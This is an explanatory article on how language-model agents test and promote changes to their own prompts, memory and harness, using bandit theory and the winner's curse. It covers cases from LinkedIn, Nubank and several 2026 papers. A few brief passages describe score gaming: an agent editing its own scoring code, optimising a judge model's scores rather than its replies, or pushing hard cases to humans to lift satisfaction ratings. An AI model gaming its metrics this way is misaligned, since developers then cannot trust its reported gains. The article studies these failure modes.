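# How language-model agents test and promote changes to their own prompts and context

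## How an agent experiments on its own prompts and context

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Its behaviour depends partly on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and partly on the text and code around the model, including the standing instruction, worked examples, tool descriptions, saved procedures and notes from earlier sessions. Engineers call this surrounding layer the harness, though some authors prefer scaffold. Software can edit a harness as easily as any other file. Since about 2023, researchers have built agents that write new versions of their own harness, test them on tasks and keep the versions that score best, without changing the weights.

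The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that editing a harness is usually faster and easier to undo than retraining a model. It is harder to tell whether an edit helped, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two tries and test sets are often small. A version can therefore score higher by luck, and if the agent keeps it, every later session starts from that version.

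### One cycle in a support assistant

LinkedIn's support assistant answers product questions, handles cancellations and transfers members to human staff. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that rewrites the assistant's system prompt, the instruction the model reads before each conversation. Writing prompts by hand had taken weeks for a single line of business, and support policies and product details change too quickly for retraining the model to keep up.

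The search usually runs once a week, and also when help articles change or quality drops. It starts from logs of past conversations, which automatic checks score for unsupported claims, missing information and policy breaches.

The proposer is the model or procedure that writes new versions. LinkedIn uses a genetic algorithm. A language model drafts a population of prompts from the company's business rules. After each round of scoring, the algorithm keeps the best few, combines them in pairs, and alters the results to make the next population. Prompts that break a business rule score zero or are removed before selection, so higher accuracy cannot make up for breaking a rule.

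*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a smaller loop, in which models sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories, starting from the instruction "Classify the customer message." The proposer, which in most runs is the same model that does the sorting, reads the current instruction, a description of the task, and four messages that the model got wrong, along with the right answers. It must return a better instruction in under 120 words. In one run, the final instruction, written entirely by the proposer, told the model to choose the most specific label that fits, avoid broad ones such as a general fee category, and give no explanation. It also included card top-ups and exchange-rate errors as examples.

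The version in use is the incumbent, and a new version not yet in use is a candidate. LinkedIn tests each candidate on the same evaluation set and scores it with rule-based checks and a second language model. In one search that Wang and colleagues report, the task was to decide whether a request called for a knowledge-base search or a human consultant, and the evaluation set held 30 labelled cases. The best prompt in the starting population got 20 cases right (66.7%), and the best prompt two rounds later got 22 (73.3%). The algorithm stores each prompt's score and never measures it again, so a prompt that got a couple of cases right by chance keeps that higher score for as long as it stays in the population.

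A prompt that wins the search must pass regression checks, which look for things that used to work and no longer do, and then a staged rollout before it becomes the new incumbent. This step is called promotion, or "commit" in several papers. LinkedIn stores the promoted prompt as a versioned file, and its software assembles the assistant's instructions from such files at run time, so the next conversation uses the new wording without a code redeployment. The assistant carries no hidden memory between sessions, and everything it has learned is stored in those files. The software can go back to the previous version if the safety measures fail.

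### Choosing what to test

The weekly cycle involves three decisions: what to test, how much evidence is needed to promote a change, and what later sessions inherit and for how long. A loop can handle one of these well and another badly.

An agent can test changes to almost any part of its harness. The loop in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) may edit prompts, skills, tools, the policy for how the agent reads and writes memory, and the policy for what it observes. Each candidate changes only one of these and comes with a note of the failure it should fix and the damage it might do. The scoring code is outside the agent's reach, because an agent that could edit it could raise its score without getting better. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes furthest in merging proposer and agent. Its agent improves its harness as an ordinary task, while running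 on that same harness.

Another choice is how many tasks to test each variant on, a variant being any version of the harness that the agent could run with. This is a bandit problem, which statisticians picture as a gambler dividing a limited supply of coins among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here the machines are variants and each coin is one scored task. In Hu and Tang's smallest loops, the proposer writes four candidates a round for 20 rounds and every candidate gets an equal share of 16 tasks, for a total of 1,280 trials. It might be better to drop an obvious failure after five tasks and give the rest of its share to two close rivals, and bandit algorithms are rules for making such choices. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, such a rule can pick which earlier version the next edit should build on.

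The casino comparison is slightly inaccurate, because a proposer creates new candidates roughly modelled on earlier winners, and casinos don't build new machines that way.

### Deciding what counts as better

The acceptance rule determines from the scores whether a candidate is promoted or rejected. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that researchers have put nearly all their effort into better proposers and left this rule almost unexamined. The usual rule is greedy acceptance, in which the candidate replaces the incumbent if it scores even slightly higher.

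The tasks whose scores decide promotions form the selection set, and most loops reuse the same tasks every round. The candidate that scores best on them has probably had some luck, so its score overstates how good it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A fair estimate requires a held-out set of tasks that play no part in writing or choosing variants. ZayxShawn selects on 40 tasks and audits on 120 others. Hu and Tang select on 16 to 256 tasks and hold back 600.

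*Infinity Machine* scores each candidate on two groups of tasks, one of them called "held-out", and rejects the candidate if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if its cost exceeds one and a half times the incumbent's. Since both scores help decide which candidates are accepted, both groups are in effect selection sets, despite the "held-out" label. The rule guards against harm more than it requires improvement, because a candidate that improves nothing can meet these conditions. A person must review gains above 0.3, presumably because a jump that large is as likely to come from a broken test as from a better agent.

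Scores come from answer keys, judge models or user behavior. An answer key gives the cleanest score, as in Hu and Tang's message sorting, where a label is right or wrong. Free-form replies seldom have a key, so developers ask another language model to judge them. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 support chats. It agreed with people 87% of the time when it rated grounding, relevance and completeness separately, and 67% when it gave only one overall score. An agent that selects changes using such a judge can end up raising the judge's scores without improving its replies. User behavior can also provide a score, such as whether users solve their problem without asking for a human.

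### Fixed task sets and live work

Offline testing runs variants on a fixed collection of tasks, typically old conversations or benchmark questions. It can test every variant on the same tasks, it can run overnight, and a bad variant harms no users, but the tasks become outdated. Live testing tries variants on real users, whose reactions are what the developer cares about. However, each conversation tests only one variant, and a weak variant gives some users worse answers.

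Most companies that publish details test changes offline first, then on live traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the digital bank Nubank. People write the changes there, rather than the agent, but the testing follows the same order. The team keeps separate versions of the instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory, so that it can swap one without rewriting the others. Model judges filter out weak variants offline. Each remaining variant starts with 1% of customer traffic while the team watches satisfaction ratings and the share of requests that customers resolve without human help.

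Live measures can mislead too. Gupta and colleagues note that an assistant can raise its satisfaction rating by handing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff.

### Agents that just take notes

Many agents skip the comparison. After a task, they write down apparent lessons and read them before later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) studies two such agents on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory condenses successful attempts into step-by-step workflows, checks them for duplicates, and adds all of them to the model's context for later tasks. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from both failures and successes and retrieves the ones that look relevant.

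Neither design calls for running the next task with and without the new note to compare the results. The agent promotes a note by writing it, on the evidence of one task. If a good tool fails once by chance, the agent can record a lesson to avoid it, which then shapes the next session. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) sets up this situation as an experiment. Some methods require more evidence before a change takes effect. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares, among others, memories that adopt a rule after a single episode with memories that activate a rule only once several episodes support it. It also includes methods that run paired checks on earlier cases before committing an edit.

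### What the next session inherits

At LinkedIn, only the prompt carries over between cycles, and it stays in use until a later cycle replaces it or a rollback removes it. Other loops also keep a record of their experiments. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the record lists each attempted edit with its rationale, the tasks it was supposed to fix and what happened. The proposer and the selector both read the whole record every round, so an old result can influence later choices even after the harness has changed.

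Inherited material also goes out of date. Tools, tasks and the underlying model all change, so a procedure that passed its test may be wrong months later. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) calls an agent's reusable procedures "skills", whether they are code or plain instructions, and treats repair, pruning and rollback as stages of a skill's life alongside its creation.

How easily a change can be reversed affects how much freedom developers give the agent. The platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) lets edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills go into service without human approval, because overwriting a file undoes the edit, though not what the agent did in the meantime. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) are stricter with a support assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. Experts must approve every change that would reach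 users, and at the time of writing no approved update to its knowledge base had gone live. Keeping the previous version also helps with repairs. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses*, an agent maintains its own harness. If an update and the first attempt to repair it both fail, the harness from one iteration earlier makes the next attempt, because a broken harness may be unable to fix itself.

### Where these agents came from

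The idea is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its future reward. Practical systems replaced the proof with a measured score. From 2023, prompt optimizers such as APE and OPRO had language models write instructions and kept those that scored well. ProTeGi in 2023 and TRIPLE in 2024 treated the choice among candidate prompts as a bandit problem, as Hu and Tang recount. Other agents accumulated know-how during the same period. Voyager (2023) built a library of executable skills, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) groups ExpeL's reusable insights and Agent Workflow Memory's routines with it. In 2025, Dynamic Cheatsheet kept a running memory of strategies and snippets that it updated after each answer, as *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided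 Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes. GEPA, a prompt optimizer from the same year, rewrites instructions by reflecting on failures. By 2026, systems often searched for changes to the whole harness. Li's collection of 124 papers on changing skill libraries and neighbouring topics has two from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

### Four kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can be used to calculate how many trials it takes to tell two variants apart, or how far a winner's score is likely to exceed its real performance. These calculations rely on assumptions, a common one being that each round uses a fresh set of test tasks, and most loops don't do this in practice.

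In a controlled experiment, a researcher can check whether a particular promotion was deserved by scoring candidates on tasks that the loop never uses for selection. The researcher then counts the promotions that brought no real improvement. Hu and Tang do this, as does ZayxShawn, but both use fairly small models and short instructions, so it is unclear how far their counts apply to an agent with a large harness and long tasks.

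Repeated runs can show whether a published gain was typical. Ye and colleagues run each system on the same tasks three times, then shuffle the task order. A single run in the benchmark's default order cannot show how much results vary between runs or with task order.

Live deployments show whether users are better off, but they seldom isolate the cause. LinkedIn randomly assigned users to its old assistant or its new one for two weeks. The new one had an evolved prompt, a different way of retrieving help articles and a new evaluation process, so any difference between the two groups can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

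## Theory: dividing trials among competing variants

Suppose a support agent can run with either of two prompts. Variant A solves 60% of requests and variant B solves 50%, but nobody knows these rates, and the only way to estimate them is to run the prompts. Each request sent to B is more likely to fail, but without running B, nobody can find out that it is worse. Statisticians have developed rules for handling this trade-off, one of which dates from 1933. The right rule for an agent depends on what its developer wants from the trials.

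### Low regret or a good final choice

One aim is to lose as little as possible while testing. Regret measures that loss by adding up, over all trials, the difference between the best variant's success rate and that of the variant the agent used. Each use of B adds 0.1 to regret, so a thousand uses mean about 100 fewer solved requests.

The other aim is to name the best variant when testing ends, regardless of how poorly the variants perform during the trials. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. The loss, called "simple regret", is the gap in performance between the best variant and the one finally chosen.

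*Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are patients, so every wrong choice during the trial matters. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream loses little by testing poor ones and cares about the product it ends up selling.

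An agent that tries variants on real users resembles the medical trial. So does a note-taking agent, because each of its trials is also part of its actual work. LinkedIn's weekly prompt search is closer to the cosmetics firm. If an offline search runs 480 evaluations and uses B for all of them, it gets about 48 fewer correct test answers, and no user sees any of them. If B is then released for a million conversations, 100,000 fewer requests are solved.

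Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more variants, the lower the regret a rule guarantees during testing, the worse its final choice can be. The rules with the lowest regret give each inferior variant only about ln n of n trials, where ln is the natural logarithm (ln 1,000 is about 7). If the best variant looks inferior at first, it may also get only about that many. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time. Its first s trials then all fail with probability 0.4 to the power s, and when s is about ln n, that probability shrinks only as a power of n. Equal division gives the best variant a fixed share of the n trials, so the probability that they all fail shrinks exponentially with n.

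Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), who introduced TRIPLE in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, conclude that prompt selection is a best-arm problem. They criticise ProTeGi for using upper confidence bounds, a rule designed for low regret. The objection is strongest for long searches. Bubeck and colleagues also found, in theory and in simulations, that low-regret rules can make better final choices than equal division when the number of trials is small or moderate. Hu and Tang's smallest loops use 1,280 trials for 80 candidates, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them.

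### Greedy choice and lock-in

The simplest rule tries each variant once and from then on uses whichever has the higher average so far. This can cause lock-in, where the agent never returns to the better variant. A fails its first trial with probability 0.4 and B succeeds on its first with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A's average is then 0, while B's average after k more trials is at least 1/(k + 1), which is always above 0. The agent therefore never tries A again and loses, on average, 0.1 solved requests per task for as long as it runs.

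Ties add to the risk. Both variants fail their first trial with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which leaves both averages at 0. If the agent then picks at random until one variant succeeds, it keeps using that variant for good. On each pick, the agent chooses A and succeeds with probability 0.30, and chooses B and succeeds with probability 0.25, so B succeeds first with probability 0.25/0.55, or 45%. This raises the total chance of lock-in to at least 29%.

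A note-taking agent that gives up a tool after one failure is following much the same rule.

When the gap between variants is small, extra initial trials do little to stop greedy choice from permanently abandoning the better one. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies greedy choice after N initial trials of each variant. The chance that A fails all its initial trials is already down to 1% at N = 5, but greedy choice can also abandon the better variant if it merely falls somewhat behind and stays there. If the gap is smaller than about 1/√N, the probability that greedy choice never returns to the better variant is at least of order 1/√N, so four times as many initial trials only halve this lower bound. For a gap of ten percentage points, the bound applies up to roughly 100 trials of each variant, ignoring constants that the proof leaves open. Beyond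 that, it drops quickly.

Banihashem and colleagues show that choosing cautiously, by the low end of each variant's plausible range, fails about as often as choosing by the average. Choosing optimistically, by the high end, helps even if only a small fraction of the choices are made that way.

Lock-in can persist even when every session experiments a little for its own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied a model with two options and a small penalty per try. Each newcomer sees all earlier results, makes a fixed number of choices and wants the best outcome from those choices alone. However long the sessions are, there is a positive probability that newcomers eventually stop trying the better option. An agent that shares its records between sessions but lets each session look after itself is in a similar position, though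 the proof does not cover variants that change.

### Rules that keep trying the rivals

A simple fix is to pick a variant at random on a small fraction ε of trials and be greedy on the rest. Half the random picks go to B, so with ε = 0.1, five fewer requests per thousand are solved, however long the test runs. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, show that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The right starting value depends on the gap between variants, which the developer doesn't know, and in their experiments a poor setting quickly degraded performance.

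Auer and colleagues' own rule, UCB1, needs no such setting. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The agent tries every variant once, then computes an index for each:

index = average score + √(2 ln t / s)

Here t is the number of trials so far and s is the number that went to this variant. The agent runs the variant with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a variant is tried more and grows slowly while the agent runs other variants.

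In the lock-in case, A starts with an index of 0 + 1.18 and B with 1 + 1.18, so B gets the next trial. If B keeps succeeding, then after six total trials A's index has risen to 1.89 and B's has fallen to 1.85, so A gets the seventh. If B fails along the way, A gets its second trial sooner.

Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 runs a variant that trails the best one by Δ at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times in n trials. For a gap of 0.1 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 7,400 trials, which is more than the variant would get from an even split. At n = 100,000 it is about 9,200, or 9% of the total. This limit is a worst case, and UCB1 may do far better, but the theorem guarantees very little at the budgets agents usually have.

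Thompson sampling, the rule from 1933, replaces the bonus with random draws. The agent represents its belief about each variant's success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1. The belief usually starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. After a successes and b failures, it becomes Beta(1 + a, 1 + b), with mean (1 + a)/(2 + a + b). For each new trial, the agent draws one random rate from every variant's curve and runs the variant with the highest draw. The agent therefore runs each variant with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

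After A has failed once and B has succeeded once, the beliefs are Beta(1, 2) and Beta(2, 1), with densities 2(1 − x) and 2x. A goes next if B's draw falls below A's, which has probability x² when A's draw is x. The chance that A goes next is therefore the integral of 2(1 − x)x² from 0 to 1, which is 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6. If A gets that trial and fails again, its chance drops to 1/10. The chance never reaches zero, so A can still get more trials after a run of bad luck.

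The regret of both UCB1 and Thompson sampling grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is about the best any rule can do. This slow growth depends on the uncertainty term continuing to widen. Banihashem and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that if a developer fixes the term's width, for instance by dropping ln t from the UCB1 bonus to save trials, permanent lock-in becomes possible again, though it is rarer when the fixed width is larger.

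### Successive halving

When only the final choice matters, the agent can discard weak variants and give their trials to the survivors. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a rule of this kind, called successive or sequential halving. It divides the budget into equal rounds, tests all remaining variants equally within a round, and drops the lower-scoring half at the end of it. With 8 prompts and 480 evaluations there are three rounds of 160:

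| Round | Prompts left | Evaluations each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 |

Equal division would give every prompt 60. Under halving each finalist gets 140 evaluations, 80 of them in the final round.

The opening round is the weak point because each prompt gets only 20 evaluations. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and the other seven succeed 50% of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best prompt has about a one in five chance of being eliminated in this round. Over all three rounds, halving finds the best prompt about 61% of the time if each round counts only its own results, against 57% for equal division, which is a small gain for a harder procedure. Halving saves more evaluations when some prompts are obviously bad, since it stops testing them after 20 evaluations each.

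### How many trials are enough

The clearest known limit on the error belongs to a relative of halving called successive rejects, which drops one variant at a time. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, give it as follows. With K variants and T trials, the probability of choosing a wrong variant is at most

K(K − 1)/2 × exp( −(T − K) / (ln(2K) × H₂) )

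H₂ measures how hard the problem is. With the variants ranked from best to worst, H₂ is the largest value of a variant's rank divided by the square of its gap to the best, excluding the best variant itself. When seven prompts all trail the best by 0.1, H₂ is 8/0.01 = 800.

For 480 trials the formula gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on the error rate. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 14,000 trials. If the gaps were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would take about 3,500, because doubling the gap cuts the trials needed to a quarter. Real error rates are lower than the bound, as the 57% and 61% above show, but detecting small improvements takes many trials under any rule.

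Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over all the inferior variants. Carpentier and Locatelli also show that, unless a rule is given H in advance, its error on some problems can't fall faster than roughly exp(−T/(ln K × H)). Many researchers had expected the ln K to be avoidable. The constants in the proof are large, so the result shows how the error scales but can't be used to plan a particular test.

The number of candidates therefore matters as well as their quality. A proposer that writes a hundred near-copies of the incumbent makes testing harder, even if one of them is slightly better.

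### When new variants keep arriving

All of these guarantees assume a fixed list of variants with fixed success rates. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, list bandit settings that relax some of these assumptions, including rates that drift, choices that depend on context, and delayed results. Agents often need several of these relaxations at once.

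In a self-improving loop, the list of variants grows. UCB1 gives each new variant a trial and then a large exploration bonus, so if new variants are proposed often, the agent can end up constantly testing them. Halving needs the full list at the start. A loop can run halving again each round, but each run then gets only a small part of the budget.

Greedy choice looks better with many candidates than it did with two. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that with success-or-failure scores, greedy choice discards every variant whose first trial fails, yet it beats more careful rules when there are many variants and few trials. If ten variants each succeed 60% of the time, the chance that all ten fail their first trial is about 1 in 10,000, so at least one almost certainly survives, and any survivor is as good as the others. Theorists have shown that greedy choice works well in the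 long run when the number of variants is much larger than the square root of the number of trials and the variants' success rates are spread evenly and independently. With 1,280 trials, the square root is about 36, so 80 candidates meet the first condition, at least loosely. The second condition is doubtful, because candidates modelled on earlier winners can all share the same weakness.

Another way to cope with long lists is to share results between similar prompts. Shi and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then use each prompt's results to update the estimates for prompts with similar numbers. This saves trials if similarly worded prompts perform similarly, but fails when one word, such as "not", changes what the prompt does. Sharing results doesn't rule out lock-in either. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes problems in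 which greedy choice can get stuck forever on a decoy, even though results on one option inform the estimates of others.

### When a variant's value changes

A prompt's success rate can also shift as the memory, tools or model around it change. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case, in which a language model picks a series of actions and its prompt includes the results so far. Later actions tend to score higher because the model has more results to draw on. A prompt that the agent tries late can therefore look better than an equally good one it tried early.

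Changing two components at once causes the same problem. Kong and colleagues optimise both the instructions and the worked examples, and the score of a set of examples shifts whenever the instructions change. Testing every combination avoids this but multiplies the number of variants, so ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100.

The usual remedy is to discount old results, for example by multiplying each result's weight by 0.99 after every trial. With that factor, an average never becomes more precise than about 200 undiscounted results would make it, which leaves a typical error of 3.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. A lower factor makes the average respond to changes sooner but also makes it noisier. When the underlying model changes on a known date, it may be better to discard the old scores and test again.

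Discounting fixes lock-in only if the agent also becomes less certain of a variant's value as the evidence about it fades, for example by letting A's Beta belief drift back towards Beta(1, 1). Otherwise, A's single failure keeps its average at 0, however little weight that failure has.

Kong and colleagues take a different approach, adapted from a rule called EXP3, which makes no assumption that rates stay fixed. Their method adds up estimated scores for each variant, calls the total S, and uses variant i with probability

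exp(ηSᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ)

where η sets how strongly the agent favours high totals. With η = 1 and totals of 10 and 9, the leader gets 73% of the trials and its rival 27%. A small neural network supplies estimates for prompts the agent hasn't run. Methods of this family aim to match the best single variant in hindsight. That is a weak standard if A was best in spring and B in autumn, since an agent that used A throughout would meet it.

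### When results arrive late

A support team may not know until next week whether a customer had to write again. If the agent updates UCB1's indices only when outcomes arrive, it sends all the traffic in the meantime to one variant. Thompson sampling works better with this delay because its random draws still spread the traffic. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (Ariu, Kato and colleagues, 2021) describes testing in waves, where all the results of a wave arrive at its end. After one failure for A and one success for B, Thompson sampling would give A 100 of the 600 conversations in a wave and B 500. A bad variant keeps its share until the wave is over.

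Exploration sampling, a version for best-arm identification, replaces each variant's probability p of being the best with p(1 − p), rescaled so that the shares add up to one. With two variants, both always get half, so A and B would get 300 conversations each. No variant gets more than half, so some trials still go to the leader's closest rivals. Kasy and Sautmann, who proposed the method, claimed that its error falls at the fastest possible rate for a rule of its kind. Ariu and colleagues found a counterexample and proved a weaker claim.

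### When the best variant depends on the task

Suppose prompt A solves 80% of billing questions and 40% of technical ones, while prompt B solves 50% and 60%. If half the questions are of each type, A solves 60% overall and B 55%, so a search for the single best prompt would pick A. An agent that used A for billing and B for technical questions would solve 70%.

Contextual bandits are rules that take the task into account when choosing a variant. The simplest keeps separate scores for each type of task, but with ten types, each gets about a tenth of the trials, and lock-in can occur separately within each type. Other versions share data across tasks by assuming a formula, often linear, that relates features of the task to the score. They learn faster if the formula is roughly right. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that, under a linear formula, greedy choice has close to the best possible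 regret when tasks are varied enough, because different tasks lead the agent to try different variants without deliberate exploration.

### Comparing variants by preference

If one week's requests are harder than the last week's, a variant tested in the harder week scores lower and looks worse than it is. Asking a person or a model to choose the better of two variants' replies removes this problem, since both get the same request. This comparison also works for tasks such as rewriting an email, where people find it easier to choose between two replies than to score one.

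Each comparison takes two runs, and 8 variants make 28 possible pairs. The results show which variant is preferred but not by how much, so a developer can't tell whether the better variant is worth a higher running cost. Preferences may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which leaves no winner to promote. One reply wins the comparison even when both are wrong.

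## Theory: why the best-scoring variant is overrated

Whichever rule divides the trials, the agent usually promotes the variant with the highest score. Suppose four prompts each solve 60% of requests, and the agent runs each on 16 tasks. A prompt gets 9.6 right on average, but the luckiest of the four typically gets about 12. The agent promotes that prompt and records a success rate of 75%, but the rate falls back to 60% in use.

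Picking the highest of the four scores introduced a bias that none of them had before the agent chose. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this effect for decisions in general. Animal breeders have allowed for it since at least the 1930s. Cows with the highest milk yields owe part of their lead to good feed or a good season, so their daughters inherit only some of it. The breeder's equation predicts the daughters' improvement by multiplying the parents' lead by the heritability, the share of the variation in yield that is genetic. Hu and Tang apply this reasoning to their prompt-rewriting loops.

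### Inflation and overstatement

Suppose the starting prompt scores 50% on the selection set and 45% on held-out tasks, while the final prompt scores 70% and 52%. Inflation is a prompt's selection-set score minus its held-out score, so it is 5 points for the starting prompt and 18 for the final one. The loop reports a gain of 20 points, but the real gain is 7. The overstatement is therefore 13 points, and it always equals the final inflation minus the starting inflation. If the selection set is easy, both prompts have high inflation, but the overstatement may still be small.

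*Valuing Winners* (2026) compares definitions of the winner's curse used for randomized experiments. Suppose the chosen prompt scores 70% but really solves 60% of tasks, while a rival would have solved 65%. Some researchers subtract the chosen option's true value from its score and get 10 points. Others subtract the true value of the best available option and get 5. Hu and Tang use the chosen prompt's true value, which a developer needs to know before trusting a reported gain.

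### The noise in one comparison

Hu and Tang's model starts with a paired comparison of the candidate and the incumbent on the same n tasks. Each task scores +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average of these scores. The true gain, Δ, is the average over all the tasks the agent could face.

Let q be the share of tasks on which the two prompts differ. The square of the count is 1 on those tasks and 0 on the rest, so its average is q, and the variance per task is

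v = q − Δ²

Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, which gives v/n and a typical error of √(v/n).

Suppose the candidate alone solves 11% of tasks and the incumbent alone solves 9%. The true gain is 2 points and v is almost 0.20. With 16 tasks, the typical error is 11 points, more than five times the gain. With 256 tasks, it is 2.8 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,000 tasks. In Hu and Tang's runs, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

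When a proposer writes several candidates at once, their errors are related, because they all face the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those tasks, every candidate's measured gain is too high by the same amount. The model therefore splits the measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The true gains have an average of μ (mu) and a standard deviation of s. Both errors average zero on a fresh set of tasks. Their variances add up to e² = v/n, so e is the standard deviation of the total error. The standard deviation of each variant's own error is d.

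A loop can estimate d, the standard deviation of a candidate's own error, by comparing candidates with each other, since the error they share cancels out. The difference between two candidates' scores includes each candidate's own error, so half of its variance is d². In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidates' own error made up 44% to 60% of the total noise variance, and luck in the incumbent's score accounted for the rest.

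### The best of K candidates

The shared error moves all K candidates up or down together, so it has no effect on which one comes first. What separates them is true gain plus own error, which together have standard deviation √(s² + d²). The highest of K random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, κ (kappa) standard deviations above the mean. For four draws κ is 1.03, for 16 it is 1.77, and for 100 it is about 2.5. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate in its round is therefore

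κ × √(s² + d²)

True differences contribute s² of the variance s² + d², so on average the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + d²). This fraction plays the role of heritability in the breeder's equation. The rest of the lead is luck, and it gives the winner's curse:

expected overstatement = κ × d² / √(s² + d²)

Suppose four candidates are equally good, so s = 0, and the own-error variance is 0.05 per task. With 16 tasks, d is √(0.05/16), or 5.6 points, and the expected overstatement is 1.03 × 5.6 = 5.8 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 256 reduces the expected overstatement to 1.4 points. With 16 tasks but 16 equally good candidates instead of four, the expected overstatement is 9.9 points.

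If the candidates do differ, with s = 3 points, the winner of four on 16 tasks leads the average by 6.5 points, of which 1.5 reflect a real difference. It is still the most likely of the four to be the best, but its score should be revised well downward.

When a loop has a fixed budget, testing more candidates on fewer tasks each raises the winner's measured lead much more than its real lead. With 256 evaluations a round, a loop can test 16 candidates on 16 tasks each or four candidates on 64 tasks each. With s = 3, the same formula gives a measured lead of 11.2 points for the best of 16 and 4.2 points for the best of four, but their real leads are nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 points.

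These figures rely on bell curves. Real proposals include occasional disasters, which increase s without making the good candidates any better, so the formula overestimates how much of the winner's lead is real.

### Promotion selects for luck again

The winner's curse described so far applies to the top-scoring candidate whether or not the agent promotes it. Greedy acceptance promotes that candidate only if its measured gain is above zero. When most proposals are harmful, the scores of those that pass are unusually inflated by luck.

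Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate whose true performance is worse than the incumbent's by e, one standard deviation of the test noise. The error in its measured effect averages zero over all possible tests, but the agent promotes it only when that error exceeds +e, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is about 1.53e, where 1.53 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1 (0.242) divided by the area beyond 1 (0.159). If e is 8 points, promoting the candidate lowers real performance by 8 points, while the agent records an average gain of about 4.

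The incumbent's luck also matters, because a bad run for the incumbent makes it easier for every candidate to be accepted. When Hu and Tang put the noise levels of their own loops into the model, the expected overstatement for first-round promotions on 16 tasks was 6.0 points without the acceptance condition and 9.0 with it. The overstatement they observed was 9.1 points.

### How large a gain should be

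A developer who knows how earlier proposals turned out can correct for this bias. Suppose their true effects averaged −2 points with a spread of 3, and the noise in a test is 8 points. Before any test, the best guess about a new candidate is −2. After the test, the guess moves part of the way towards the measured gain. If the errors are independent, with no shared part, then

expected true gain = μ + s²/(s² + e²) × (measured gain − μ)

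The fraction here is 9/73, or 12%. A measured gain of 10 points moves the guess from −2 to −0.5, so the agent should still reject the candidate. Setting the expected true gain to zero and solving for the measured gain gives the promotion threshold:

threshold = −μe²/s² = 2 × 64/9 = 14.2 points

Even a measured gain of 20 points implies an expected true gain of only 0.7.

Greedy acceptance does badly under these conditions. With one candidate a round, it promotes 41% of candidates. The promoted candidates show an average measured gain of 6.1 points but reduce real performance by an average of 1.0 points.

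This Bayesian rule combines the test result with prior knowledge about the proposals. Smith and Winkler recommended the same kind of adjustment for the optimizer's curse. If the true effects and the noise both vary, greedy acceptance is optimal only when μ = 0, meaning that proposals neither help nor harm on average. If μ is positive, the threshold falls below zero, and the agent should promote some candidates that scored slightly worse than the incumbent. If all candidates have the same true effect (s = 0), the scores add no information, and the agent should promote a candidate if μ is positive and reject it if μ is negative.

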